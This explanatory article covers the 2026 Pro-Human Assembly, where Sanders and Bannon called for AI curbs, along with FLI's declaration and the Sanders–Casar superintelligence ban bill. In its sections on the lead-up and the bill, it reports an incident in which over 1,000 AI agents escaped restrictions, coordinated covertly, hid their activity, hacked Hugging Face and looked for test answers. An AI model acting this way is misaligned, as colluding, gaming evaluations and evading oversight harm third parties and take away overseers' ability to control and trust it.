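# Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly of September 2026

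## Who organised the assembly and what led up to it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit advocacy group, organised the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day political event in Washington, D.C., on September 15, 2026. The two most prominent speakers were Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump. Both demanded curbs on artificial intelligence and on the power of the people who run AI companies, though they agree on very little else. They disagreed about whether Congress or the president should impose the curbs, and about how to deal with China. The assembly's purpose, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026), was to get Congress to move faster.

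Sanders is an independent senator who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020. In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he wrote that AI kills jobs, equality, democracy and "maybe the human race". Bannon ran the right-wing site Breitbart News and then served as Trump's chief strategist. He now hosts *War Room*, a leading podcast in Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement.

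The rest of the program was about as mixed. *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios (Curi, 2026), listed the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Union leaders, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt were also due to speak, along with Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Garcia wanted Congress to protect children from AI and social media. The assembly included both that concern and the very different fear of a machine that escapes human control.

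### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Co-founder Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chairs it, and co-founder Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is its president and chief executive. FLI has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, according to its press release for the declaration that gave the assembly its name, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

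For most of its history, FLI tried to work with the AI industry. In 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for beneficial AI, and the supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. FLI's tone had changed by 2023, when it published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training its most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who later founded his own AI company, xAI, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted. No general halt followed. FLI later gathered signatures for a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Bannon was among the first to sign, so he had been an ally for some time before he walked on stage in Washington.

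Since then the institute has tried to reach the general public. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In March, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it cannot legally endorse or campaign for candidates.

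Elon Musk funded the first research grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which FLI describes as the world's first academic grant program in AI safety. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a much larger gift in 2021. He donated shiba inu tokens, a joke currency, and expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for them. FLI sold them for roughly $500 million and then turned toward political advocacy, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026).

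The gift had no conditions, and part of it serves as an endowment. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised little new money in 2025 and covered the gap from such funds. The tax filings summarised in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show revenue of $21.3 million and expenses of $17.4 million for 2024, but total assets of only $6.35 million. Most of the Buterin money must therefore be outside the entity that files that return, unless FLI has already passed it on or spent it. FLI does not depend on either party, or on the big AI companies, for its yearly budget. But its funding has come from a crypto founder and a man who now owns an AI company, which is a slightly odd basis for a campaign against the power of technology billionaires.

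Fierce critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call FLI's work "doomerism", meaning an exaggerated belief that AI will end in catastrophe. They say this work will slow innovation and let China take the lead in AI.

### Ban, pause and slowdown

Superintelligence means AI that would surpass all human intellectual abilities, but the people who want to outlaw it do not define it in quite the same way. Tegmark told reporters in March that superintelligence, "by definition, can replace every human job." Sanders, in a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called it "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control." Sanders's definition adds that people can no longer control the system. A court enforcing a ban would have to consider that difference, because a system that outperformed everyone at everything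 and still obeyed its operators would fit Tegmark's definition but arguably not Sanders's.

There are also different ways of stopping, or at least delaying, such a system, and the debate of September 2026 often ran them together.

A ban outlaws a kind of system, either permanently, as Sanders wants, or until certain conditions are met. A pause temporarily halts work on the most advanced systems, as the 2023 letter proposed. Sanders asked for both, perhaps because a ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep improving their current models up to whatever limit Congress set, while a pause would stop them now but wouldn't settle what they could build in the long run.

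In a voluntary slowdown, companies agree to go slower without a law requiring it, and any company can speed up again when it likes. It is the mildest of these options and the only one that needs no vote in Congress.

### The declaration

FLI and its allies drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the document behind the assembly, over several workshops, including a trial meeting in Manhattan, and settled the text at a conference in a New Orleans Marriott. Nguyen's report for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), put the conference in early January and the attendance at about 90, but FLI dates it to January 26–28. The guests did not know who else was coming until they arrived. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

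Bringing together people with different politics was a large part of the conference's purpose. The conference site, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has short biographies of people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Tech Institute of the union federation AFL-CIO, and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It also has biographies of Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's *War Room*, and Alan Minsky, who leads Progressive Democrats of America, the group that had urged Sanders to run for president as a Democrat.

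Aguirre opened with the idea that runs through the finished text. *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, records his argument that AI companies have stopped building tools that help people and have entered a "race to replace" them. Aguirre said the companies want general-purpose AI to replace workers and superintelligence to gain power. He thought superintelligence would not give them that power, because a machine that can improve itself tends to absorb power rather than give it to its makers. He asked the group to leave New Orleans with a declaration.

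The discussions that followed covered wealth and power, then human dignity, then freedom and privacy. In Richardson's account, left-wing and right-wing concerns mixed easily. Participants talked about unions as a counterweight to companies and about reviving manufacturing. They compared the big platforms to feudal manors, and they worried about despair among young men and about chatbots that imitate intimacy. Both sides had grievances that led back to the same few companies.

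The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry, which Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's futures program, told Nguyen was "a very deliberate design choice." Javorsky had seen corporate interests dominate other conferences through their size and funding. The biographies include at least one exception, Connor Leahy, listed as chief executive of Conjecture, a small AI safety startup. Aguirre said the approach had also changed since Asilomar because old colleagues now ran giant companies, and the US government, the only body that could have restrained them, was backing them instead.

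The participants agreed quickly, and even the least popular position won the approval of 94% of those present. That is remarkable for a group that included people from both *War Room* and the Progressive Democrats, but FLI had picked the guests and left out the people most likely to object. Javorsky seemed aware of the problem and said the group had to check its ideas with "real people", which FLI did through its own poll.

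FLI released the declaration on March 4, 2026. Its 33 principles fall under five themes. (Dawn counted 34, probably because an earlier version printed one principle twice.)

| Theme | Number of principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful systems; no AI that can copy itself or resist shutdown |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; a broad sharing of the economic gains |
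| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots before release; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Legal liability for developers; independent safety standards |

The principle on superintelligence would prohibit its development until there is both broad scientific agreement that companies can do it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in." The text does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met. As written, this is softer than Sanders's permanent ban, though a consensus of that kind might never emerge.

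Two other principles better explain why the document could appeal to both a socialist and a MAGA broadcaster. The first is that AI companies "should not be exempted from regulatory oversight or receive government bailouts," which appeals to anyone still angry about the 2008 bank rescue. The second is that executives should face "criminal penalties" if they are to blame for banned systems aimed at children, or for any system that does catastrophic harm. Supporting either demand requires only a belief that rich people escape the consequences of what they do, not an opinion on how intelligent machines may become.

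The declaration's omissions are just as useful to a coalition, because signatories did not have to take sides on most of the questions that later divided Sanders and Bannon. The declaration does not mention China or data centers, and it does not specify whether Congress or the president should carry it out. It does state that big decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support and should not come by "unilateral corporate or government decree," which fits a bill in Congress better than an order from the White House.

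Signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) was a loose commitment. In the Future of Life Institute's PDF edition, the preamble about the "race to replace" carries the institute's name alone, and the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles that follow.

The signatories include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the British billionaire Richard Branson and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Among the organisations that signed are the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Anyone can add a name, and the list now includes a school bus driver, a twelve-year-old and a few engineers who give Google or Meta as their employer. The Heritage Foundation and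 the American Civil Liberties Union are not listed, although people from both have biographies on the conference site.

Sanders, Casar and Blackburn are not among the signatories of FLI's declaration. Sanders is linked to it through Minsky and the Progressive Democrats of America, who did sign. Bannon had also signed it, but Sanders came with his own demands, so the common picture of the two as joint backers of one program is slightly inaccurate.

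FLI at first gave The Verge the impression that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had signed, but the signatory is the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity. The Project Liberty Institute also signed, and it attached a statement that politely raises the document's main weakness, its lack of detail. The institute strongly backs the vision of AI that serves people, but adds that the provisions on liability and on competition among AI companies "will need elaboration" before they can become policy.

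Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration but could not get to New Orleans. Her argument for it was tactical: a teachers' union can put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety by itself, but joining with other unions, churches and some allies from the opposing party might make them nervous.

### The first half of September 2026

Events in the two weeks before the assembly gave that coalition a much larger audience. The coalition could already point to a scare in July, when AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

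On September 3 Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and repeated his demand for a pause on advanced AI development. Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

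A warning then came from inside the industry when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over fears about safety. Coxon, a researcher, had previously worked for OpenAI. Axios ran an interview with him on September 9, the same day that Sanders's AI briefing for senators made news. His resignation did not prove that the danger was real, but his warning was harder to dismiss as an outsider's because he had worked at two of the leading companies and had given up a job at one of them.

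By the weekend of September 12 and 13, some leaders of the AI companies were asking for restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and leaders at OpenAI also called for slower development so that people could keep the technology under control. They endorsed a slowdown, whereas Sanders wanted a pause and the declaration called for a ban, but the difference was easy to miss in that weekend's headlines.

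President Trump responded on Sunday, September 13, treating the warnings as exaggerated. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI, wins." He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails," but complained that "a lot of negative forces" were raising the subject when they should not.

Other lawmakers were pressing Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to pass AI safeguards. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," Johnson told CNN that weekend, and he warned against any emergency session to regulate AI. Like Trump, he accepted some guardrails in principle. But he held that AI companies, not Congress, should be responsible for policing safety, although leaders of two of those companies had just said that development was going too fast.

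Sanders and Bannon drew the opposite conclusion in almost the same terms. Sanders had written on September 3 that if the heads of the AI companies admit they are losing control of a dangerous technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more powerful, and that the future should not rest with "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." In a statement to Curi published on the eve of the assembly, Bannon took the weekend's appeals as a confession: "The Oligarchs are finally being forced to admit they've lied from the beginning." By then, Coxon had also agreed to speak at the assembly.

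## What Sanders and Bannon said on September 15

The assembly took place at the Marriott Marquis, a hotel a few blocks from the White House. It was invitation-only, but the cable network C-SPAN broadcast it live. The New York Times reported that several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web.

The details about the hotel, the invitations and the broadcast come from the World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), an attack on the event. The Trotskyist outlet objected to Sanders and union leaders sharing a platform with the far right, so its writer had good reason to pick out the most embarrassing pairings of speakers, but little reason to invent details such as where it was held.

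### The program

The members of Congress on the platform came from both parties. The World Socialist Web Site lists the Democrats Casar and Senator Richard Blumenthal, and the Republicans Blackburn and Chip Roy, a Texan who helps lead the hard-right House Freedom Caucus. Roy told the audience that "God gave us dominion over this planet", a religious version of the declaration's demand that humans stay in charge. Advance reports had also named Casar and Blackburn, but Blumenthal and Roy appear only in this account.

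According to the same account, three union leaders spoke: Weingarten of the teachers' federation, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA and Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO. Shuler's presence is the most interesting because the AFL-CIO had left the signing of the declaration to its Tech Institute. Her speech brought the main federation closer to the campaign without committing it to the 33 principles.

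Amy Kremer of the Trump movement was there. Her earlier group, Women for America First, organised the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021, the day Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. She now runs Humans First, which was sending a bus on a 35-stop "Data Center Revolt" tour.

The daytime sessions covered a wide range of harms. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026), a Bloomberg report, described a panel on children's online safety where two parents talked about the harmful and misleading conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves. Ashley Judd discussed how AI can reflect bias against women. Experts from FLI spoke about automated weapons and superintelligence without human oversight. The audience included the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and the investor Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty. The announced program also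 included clergy, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Jacob Coxon.

Casar called for an end to the AI arms race. The line "we all still breathe the same air", which appears under the headline of Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), adapts a passage from John F. Kennedy's 1963 speech announcing talks with the Soviet Union on a nuclear test ban. The allusion suited Casar's wish for a deal with a rival power. He was also hopeful about Congress, telling the audience that "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections", as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

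The World Socialist Web Site reports that the assembly launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations, focused on the state legislatures that would meet in January. A "freeze AI" campaign also began there and called a national walkout for October 20. The Pro-Human AI Coalition exists and is about that size, and its website lists McCourt and FLI's Aguirre among the co-founders. The coalition's website also describes plans beyond state lobbying, including designing safer AI systems and working with countries other than the United States and China.

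Sanders and Bannon gave separate speeches, one straight after the other, though headlines had them sharing a stage. Max Tegmark introduced both men, presenting Sanders as someone with "the courage to speak truth to power, even when it's costly" and using almost the same language for Bannon. Because Bannon went second, he could respond to Sanders, but Sanders had no turn to reply. Their disagreements that day therefore emerge mostly from comparing the two speeches, and neither man had to defend his plan against the other's objections.

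The politics outside the hotel had become less friendly to AI restrictions since the weekend. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on Monday after the companies' leaders called for a slower pace, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026). That same day, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax" and rejected new federal rules in a series of social media posts, Shepard and Birnbaum reported. On Sunday he had still allowed for guardrails. Speaker Johnson had said lawmakers would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, but on Tuesday he again ruled out a moratorium.

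### Sanders's speech

Sanders said that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie."

Sanders's gravest warning was that "if AI surpasses human intelligence, as many scientists believe could happen," it "will escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences." He presented such an AI as a possibility, citing scientists, but stated as a certainty that it would then escape control. He gave no argument for that claim in the passages that reporters quoted.

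If Sanders is right that greater intelligence always brings a loss of control, then his definition of superintelligence and Tegmark's no longer differ, and a permanent ban is the natural response. But if engineers could build a very intelligent system that people still controlled, the declaration's conditional prohibition would be enough, because it would last only until they showed they could do this. Someone could share Sanders's fear of uncontrolled AI and still think a permanent ban goes too far.

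Sanders then said AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs, wiping out entire professions" and make it harder for young people to get started. This argument is separate from his previous one. AI could replace an accountant or a call center worker without being smarter than every human, and it would do more damage to employment if it reliably did what its owners told it to. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't prevent these job losses, though a pause on advanced AI might delay the ones that depend on better models than companies already have.

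The complaint about power also applies to AI that works well. Sanders said that nearly all the decisions about AI's development had come from "a handful of the richest people in the world." Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una "Asamblea Pro-Humanos"* (2026) reports that he also said the public had had almost no say in a revolution that is transforming the world, even though Americans supposedly live in a democracy. He has made the same argument about banks and drug companies for decades, and it doesn't require his listeners to believe anything unusual about machines.

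Sanders also blamed the government. He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing." The criticism of Congress was fairly generous to the Republicans in the room because it blamed both parties equally. It also applied to Sanders himself, who has sat in Congress since 1991, although he had held a Senate briefing on the dangers of AI the week before. The criticism of Trump was much harder for Bannon to let pass.

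Sanders welcomed the AI companies' new caution more warmly than one might expect. In the essay that had set off the weekend's debate, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised to hold back development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the threats. His two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the July break-in at Hugging Face, during which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had worked together without anyone noticing. Amodei also asked policymakers for transparency rules and outside audits of new systems. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, his bitter rivals, quickly endorsed the essay.

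Sanders called the pledges "a start, but it's not enough." He compared the situation to a car speeding toward a cliff, whose driver has to brake hard and not "just ease up on the gas." Easing up stands for the companies' voluntary slowdown, and braking for the pause that Sanders wanted the government to impose. Stan quotes a shorter version that leaves out the gas pedal and so loses this contrast.

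Sanders's office gives a reason for not relying on promises in its description of his superintelligence bill. It lists earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their technology outran their ability to keep it safe, and argues that none of the companies took meaningful steps to back them up. Under a voluntary pledge, the company itself decides when the danger is great enough to stop. If the companies replied that they had no promise to keep because the condition had not yet been met, that reply would therefore mostly help Sanders's case.

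The speech contained three specific requests, each to a different audience:

- Trump should negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at their summit the following week, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.
- Congress should pass the bill banning superintelligence that Sanders and Casar planned to introduce, also the following week.
- AI executives should stop pouring money into super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, when these target candidates "who are fighting for serious guardrails on AI."

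The third request is the most modest and the only one that the people concerned could have met that afternoon. The treaty is more awkward for Sanders. He wanted Congress to take charge and had just called the president's grasp of the subject embarrassing, but only a president can negotiate with Xi.

A day later, Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, also backed a pause on advanced AI. The companies' warnings may have influenced her as much as anything Sanders said.

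### Bannon's speech

Bannon said Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk." He then responded to the insult to Trump, saying, "Obviously he and I have a quite different opinion of the president." He added that they were trying to get above partisanship "and we have to."

Trump had called the fear of an AI catastrophe a hoax the day before, which is incompatible with thinking that Sanders had described the risk well. Bannon agreed with Sanders about the danger but stayed personally loyal to Trump. Reuters had noted before the event that Bannon blamed the technology companies for Trump's unwillingness to regulate AI, which let him hold both positions. That explanation spares Trump the blame, but it implies that the companies can mislead him fairly easily.

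Bannon sounded much like Sanders when he spoke about the companies. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," he said. "We can't do it." Sanders had used the word "oligarchs" for the same people in his statement of September 3. Bannon's complaint was about status as well as money. He objected to ordinary people having to hope that a few executives would treat them well.

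Bannon added that AI executives want "to socialize all the risk with the American people", through bailouts if necessary, and "to keep all the upside." Socialising risk means making the public bear the losses from a private bet, as banks did in 2008, when the government rescued them after their shareholders and managers had kept the profits for years. Bannon expected AI companies to do the same, with taxpayers covering the damage from a failed investment boom or perhaps from a dangerous system.

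The argument explains why Bannon distrusted the weekend's warnings, which Sanders had treated as a partial success. Bannon thought the executives were turning a crisis to their own advantage. Amodei's essay gives this view only limited support, since he asked for transparency and audits, not a bailout. Still, a giant can more easily afford rules that cost every company the same than a small competitor can, and a company that has warned everybody about a danger may find it easier to ask for public help later. Bannon was predicting what the companies would want, and the declaration he had signed included a principle against bailouts as a precaution.

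Bannon called for executive action instead of legislation. Legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while," he said, because the technology, the opportunities and "the bottomless pit abyss of the downside" were all complicated. "This is going to have to be executive action." The congressional calendar also made quick legislation unlikely, since the House was due to leave Washington that Thursday and not return until after the November elections. Shepard and Birnbaum rated the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim. But executive action depended on the president, who had spent Monday refusing to act.

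NPR's follow-up the next day appeared on KEDM as *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). Bannon did side with Sanders rather than Trump on the danger of AI, but he was still counting on Trump for the remedy.

His most detailed demand concerned China. He wanted the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party "today", and only then turn to regulation at home. The quarantine would stop China from getting American chips, legally or on the black market, and end the theft of American technology.

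### Where they agreed and where they parted

In *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, Javaid and Huo (2026) judged the two men's policy proposals very different, and a comparison of the speeches supports this.

| Subject | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | AI smarter than people will escape control | Sanders summarised the risk well |
| AI executives | A handful of very rich people make nearly all the decisions | Citizens must not be "supplicants to the oligarchs" |
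| The companies' slowdown | A start, but not enough | Executives are exploiting a crisis |
| Who should act | Congress, with Trump negotiating abroad | Trump, by executive action |
| Trump | "Truly embarrassing" ignorance of AI | A "quite different opinion" from Sanders's |
| China | A treaty with Xi | A cutoff from American chips and technology |
| What companies may not build | Superintelligence, with a pause on other advanced AI | Tougher restrictions, with no specific limit reported |

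Sanders and Bannon agreed about the danger and who was responsible for it, but they agreed less as they got closer to an actual policy. Such partial agreement is common in politics and can still be useful, just as two people who think a building is unsafe can get it closed even if they would repair it differently. But here each man's plan worked against the other's. Xi seems unlikely to sign a treaty with a government that is cutting China off from the technology, and Bannon seems unlikely to trust him to keep one.

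The last row of the table shows an important difference. Sanders named a kind of system that he wanted the law to prohibit. Bannon had supported a similar idea by signing both the superintelligence statement and the declaration, but the limits he specified on stage were mainly limits on China. An American company could have complied with all of them and kept building the same models at the same speed.

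### Did they demand a stop to AI and its data centers?

Robert Reich, labor secretary under President Bill Clinton, later wrote that Sanders and Bannon had demanded a stop to AI and its data centers. That overstates what they said about AI, and the part about data centers seems to come from elsewhere.

Sanders asked for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. Neither measure would switch off the AI systems that people already use. Bannon wanted AI to slow down and complained that Congress would take too long to pass a law with that effect. He also listed AI's "opportunities" among the things that would make such a law hard to write, which suggests that he didn't want to get rid of the technology.

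Neither the Bloomberg report nor Curi's account for Axios mentions either man calling for a halt to data centers on September 15. One of them may have raised the subject in passing, since reporters quote only part of a speech. The subject was topical, with Kremer's bus tour under way and the House preparing to vote that week on a bill about data centers and electricity prices. But if either man had made a halt one of his main demands, reporters looking for common ground between left and right would probably have noticed.

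Both men had made the demand before. During a visit to Stanford University in February 2026, Sanders again urged a temporary halt to building more AI data centers, as a way to "slow down the revolution", according to *'Slow this thing down'* from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Bannon had publicly backed the proposal by Sanders and Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban the construction of new data centers. Reich's description of data centers therefore fits the two men's earlier positions, and they agreed more on this issue than on most of what they discussed at the Marriott.

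## Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence

On September 23, 2026, eight days after the assembly, Sanders and Casar introduced the bill Sanders had promised on stage. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI and create a federal department to enforce both measures.

The sponsors' main evidence was the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the September 3 announcement from Sanders's office, reports that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. One message read, "We should obey collective." OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complained that AI was "less regulated than the average food truck."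 The agents were looking for answers to an assignment in a safety exercise, Axios explained, and they tried to hide what they were doing. Their behavior was closer to cheating on an exam than to a revolt, but it did involve hacking another company.

### What the bill would ban and pause

At first the sponsors released only a short summary. In it Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would be illegal if it met either one:

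- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Without the clause about modification, a company could switch off a few abilities before an inspection and switch them back on afterwards.

Neither definition requires that people have lost control of the system, although Sanders's post had included that condition. Under the summary, even a perfectly obedient system would be illegal if it performed well enough at enough tasks.

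The word "match" in the summary also sets a fairly low threshold. Artificial general intelligence would meet it, and OpenAI's president had suggested that the company's new model might qualify as AGI. Reports on the full text describe a higher threshold, which a system that only equals people would not meet. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds".

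Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. This made the term more confusing, because in Trump's usage Sanders was proposing to ban all AI.

The bill would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" it. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, counts six listed traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy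 a system with any one of these traits, and using it only inside the company would count as deploying it.

The pause applies to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by the amount of computing used in training. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. It also let the responsible cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule, which is useful because engineers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

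According to Stan, the pause would start immediately and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, a kind of operating license, from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

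The department would monitor the most advanced systems from development to use, and a board of outside experts would advise it. The department would supervise the removal of any dangerous capability it found, such as overriding a shutdown command, and the destruction of any system it found to be superintelligent. It would also work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

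People who broke or evaded these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a company or takes away its right to do business.

### One training run under the bill

Suppose a company plans a language model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments from which it learns. Engineers estimate the computing required by multiplying the two figures together and then multiplying by six:

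6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The run would take about 52 days on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run is over the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and well under the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

If the Sanders–Casar bill became law the day before the run was due to begin, the company would have to wait for the pause to end or shrink the run. Using 8 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would reduce the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, so the pause would no longer apply. The bans on superintelligence and precursor traits would still apply, because they depend on what a system can do, not on how much computing went into it.

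Suppose the company waits for the department to open, gets its charter, files its plan and completes the full run. Its testers then find that the model can write most of the code for the next model and choose sensible experiments for improving it. That looks like a capacity to automate AI research, so the company now possesses an illegal system, even if it never releases it.

Under the department's supervision, it could try to remove the system's ability to do AI research. But that ability depends on ordinary skills, mainly programming and mathematics, so removing it might ruin much of what customers would pay for.

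If the testers found none of the six traits, the department would still have to judge whether the model outperformed people in enough domains to count as superintelligence. The company could get final approval and release the model only after that judgment.

The company can calculate whether a run will cross the computing threshold before it spends anything on it, but it can't be sure what the model will be able to do until the model exists. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here, because someone who enriches uranium for a bomb knows what they will produce, whereas an AI company may break the law because its model turns out more capable than it expected.

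The criminal penalties make that uncertainty more serious. Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. An executive might fit that description if they approved the run after the previous model had almost shown a forbidden trait, but probably not if they had no such warning.

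### Who supports it

Sanders and Casar are the only sponsors named in their announcement and the press reports. On September 16, a week before the bill's text came out, Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause on advanced AI, which is only part of the bill.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and Cappelletti (2026) quoted two of them in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should be gambling on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." A few endorsements from companies with thousands of employees don't show what the workforce thinks, only that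 some of the people whose work the bill would stop are in favor of stopping it.

Campaigners are pressing for a similar ban in Britain, and the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One British advocate told colleagues "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

### Objections and replies

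Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, opposed the bill on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) said he thought a permanent, US-only ban on all research into superhuman AI was too broad and would guarantee that the country fell behind. He had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, and he could accept a temporary pause, even for several years.

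Marcus also called the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure what AI systems can do. A test has to define which tasks count, which people the system must beat and by how much, and the summary includes none of this. Marcus, who had only the summary to go on, worried that the gaps would let authoritarians "play games with the rules." For example, a president's appointee could rule that a company that had annoyed the president had built superintelligence, while clearing a friendlier company.

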